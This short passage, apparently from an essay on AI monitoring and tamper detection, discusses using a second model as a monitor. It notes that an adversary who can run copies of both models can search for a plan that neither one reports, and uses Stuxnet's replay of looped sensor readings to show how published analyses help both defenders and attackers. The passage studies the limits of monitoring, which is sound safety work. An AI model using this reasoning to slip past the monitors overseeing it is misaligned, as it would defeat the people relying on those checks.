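A second model can help if it has different information. One that monitors the corridor might detect a man carrying a recorder at eight o'clock and alert the first model before it makes its nine o'clock forecast. But a thief who can run copies of both models on the inputs they will receive can keep looking for a plan that neither reports.

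Learning from incidents also depends on somebody discovering them. McDonald and colleagues report that a malware-scanning service received a copy of an early version of Stuxnet in November 2007. Langner writes that no antivirus company understood it at the time, and that it might never have come to light without the later version, which was much easier to spot. Until the early version came to light, nobody could have trained a model on it.

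Publishing a case of tampering also helps attackers. Langner expected other countries to copy Stuxnet's methods, and published his analysis so that plant owners could protect themselves. A predictor trained on that analysis might learn to expect looped sensor readings, but an attacker who had read it would know to record more than the 21 seconds of readings that Stuxnet replayed.
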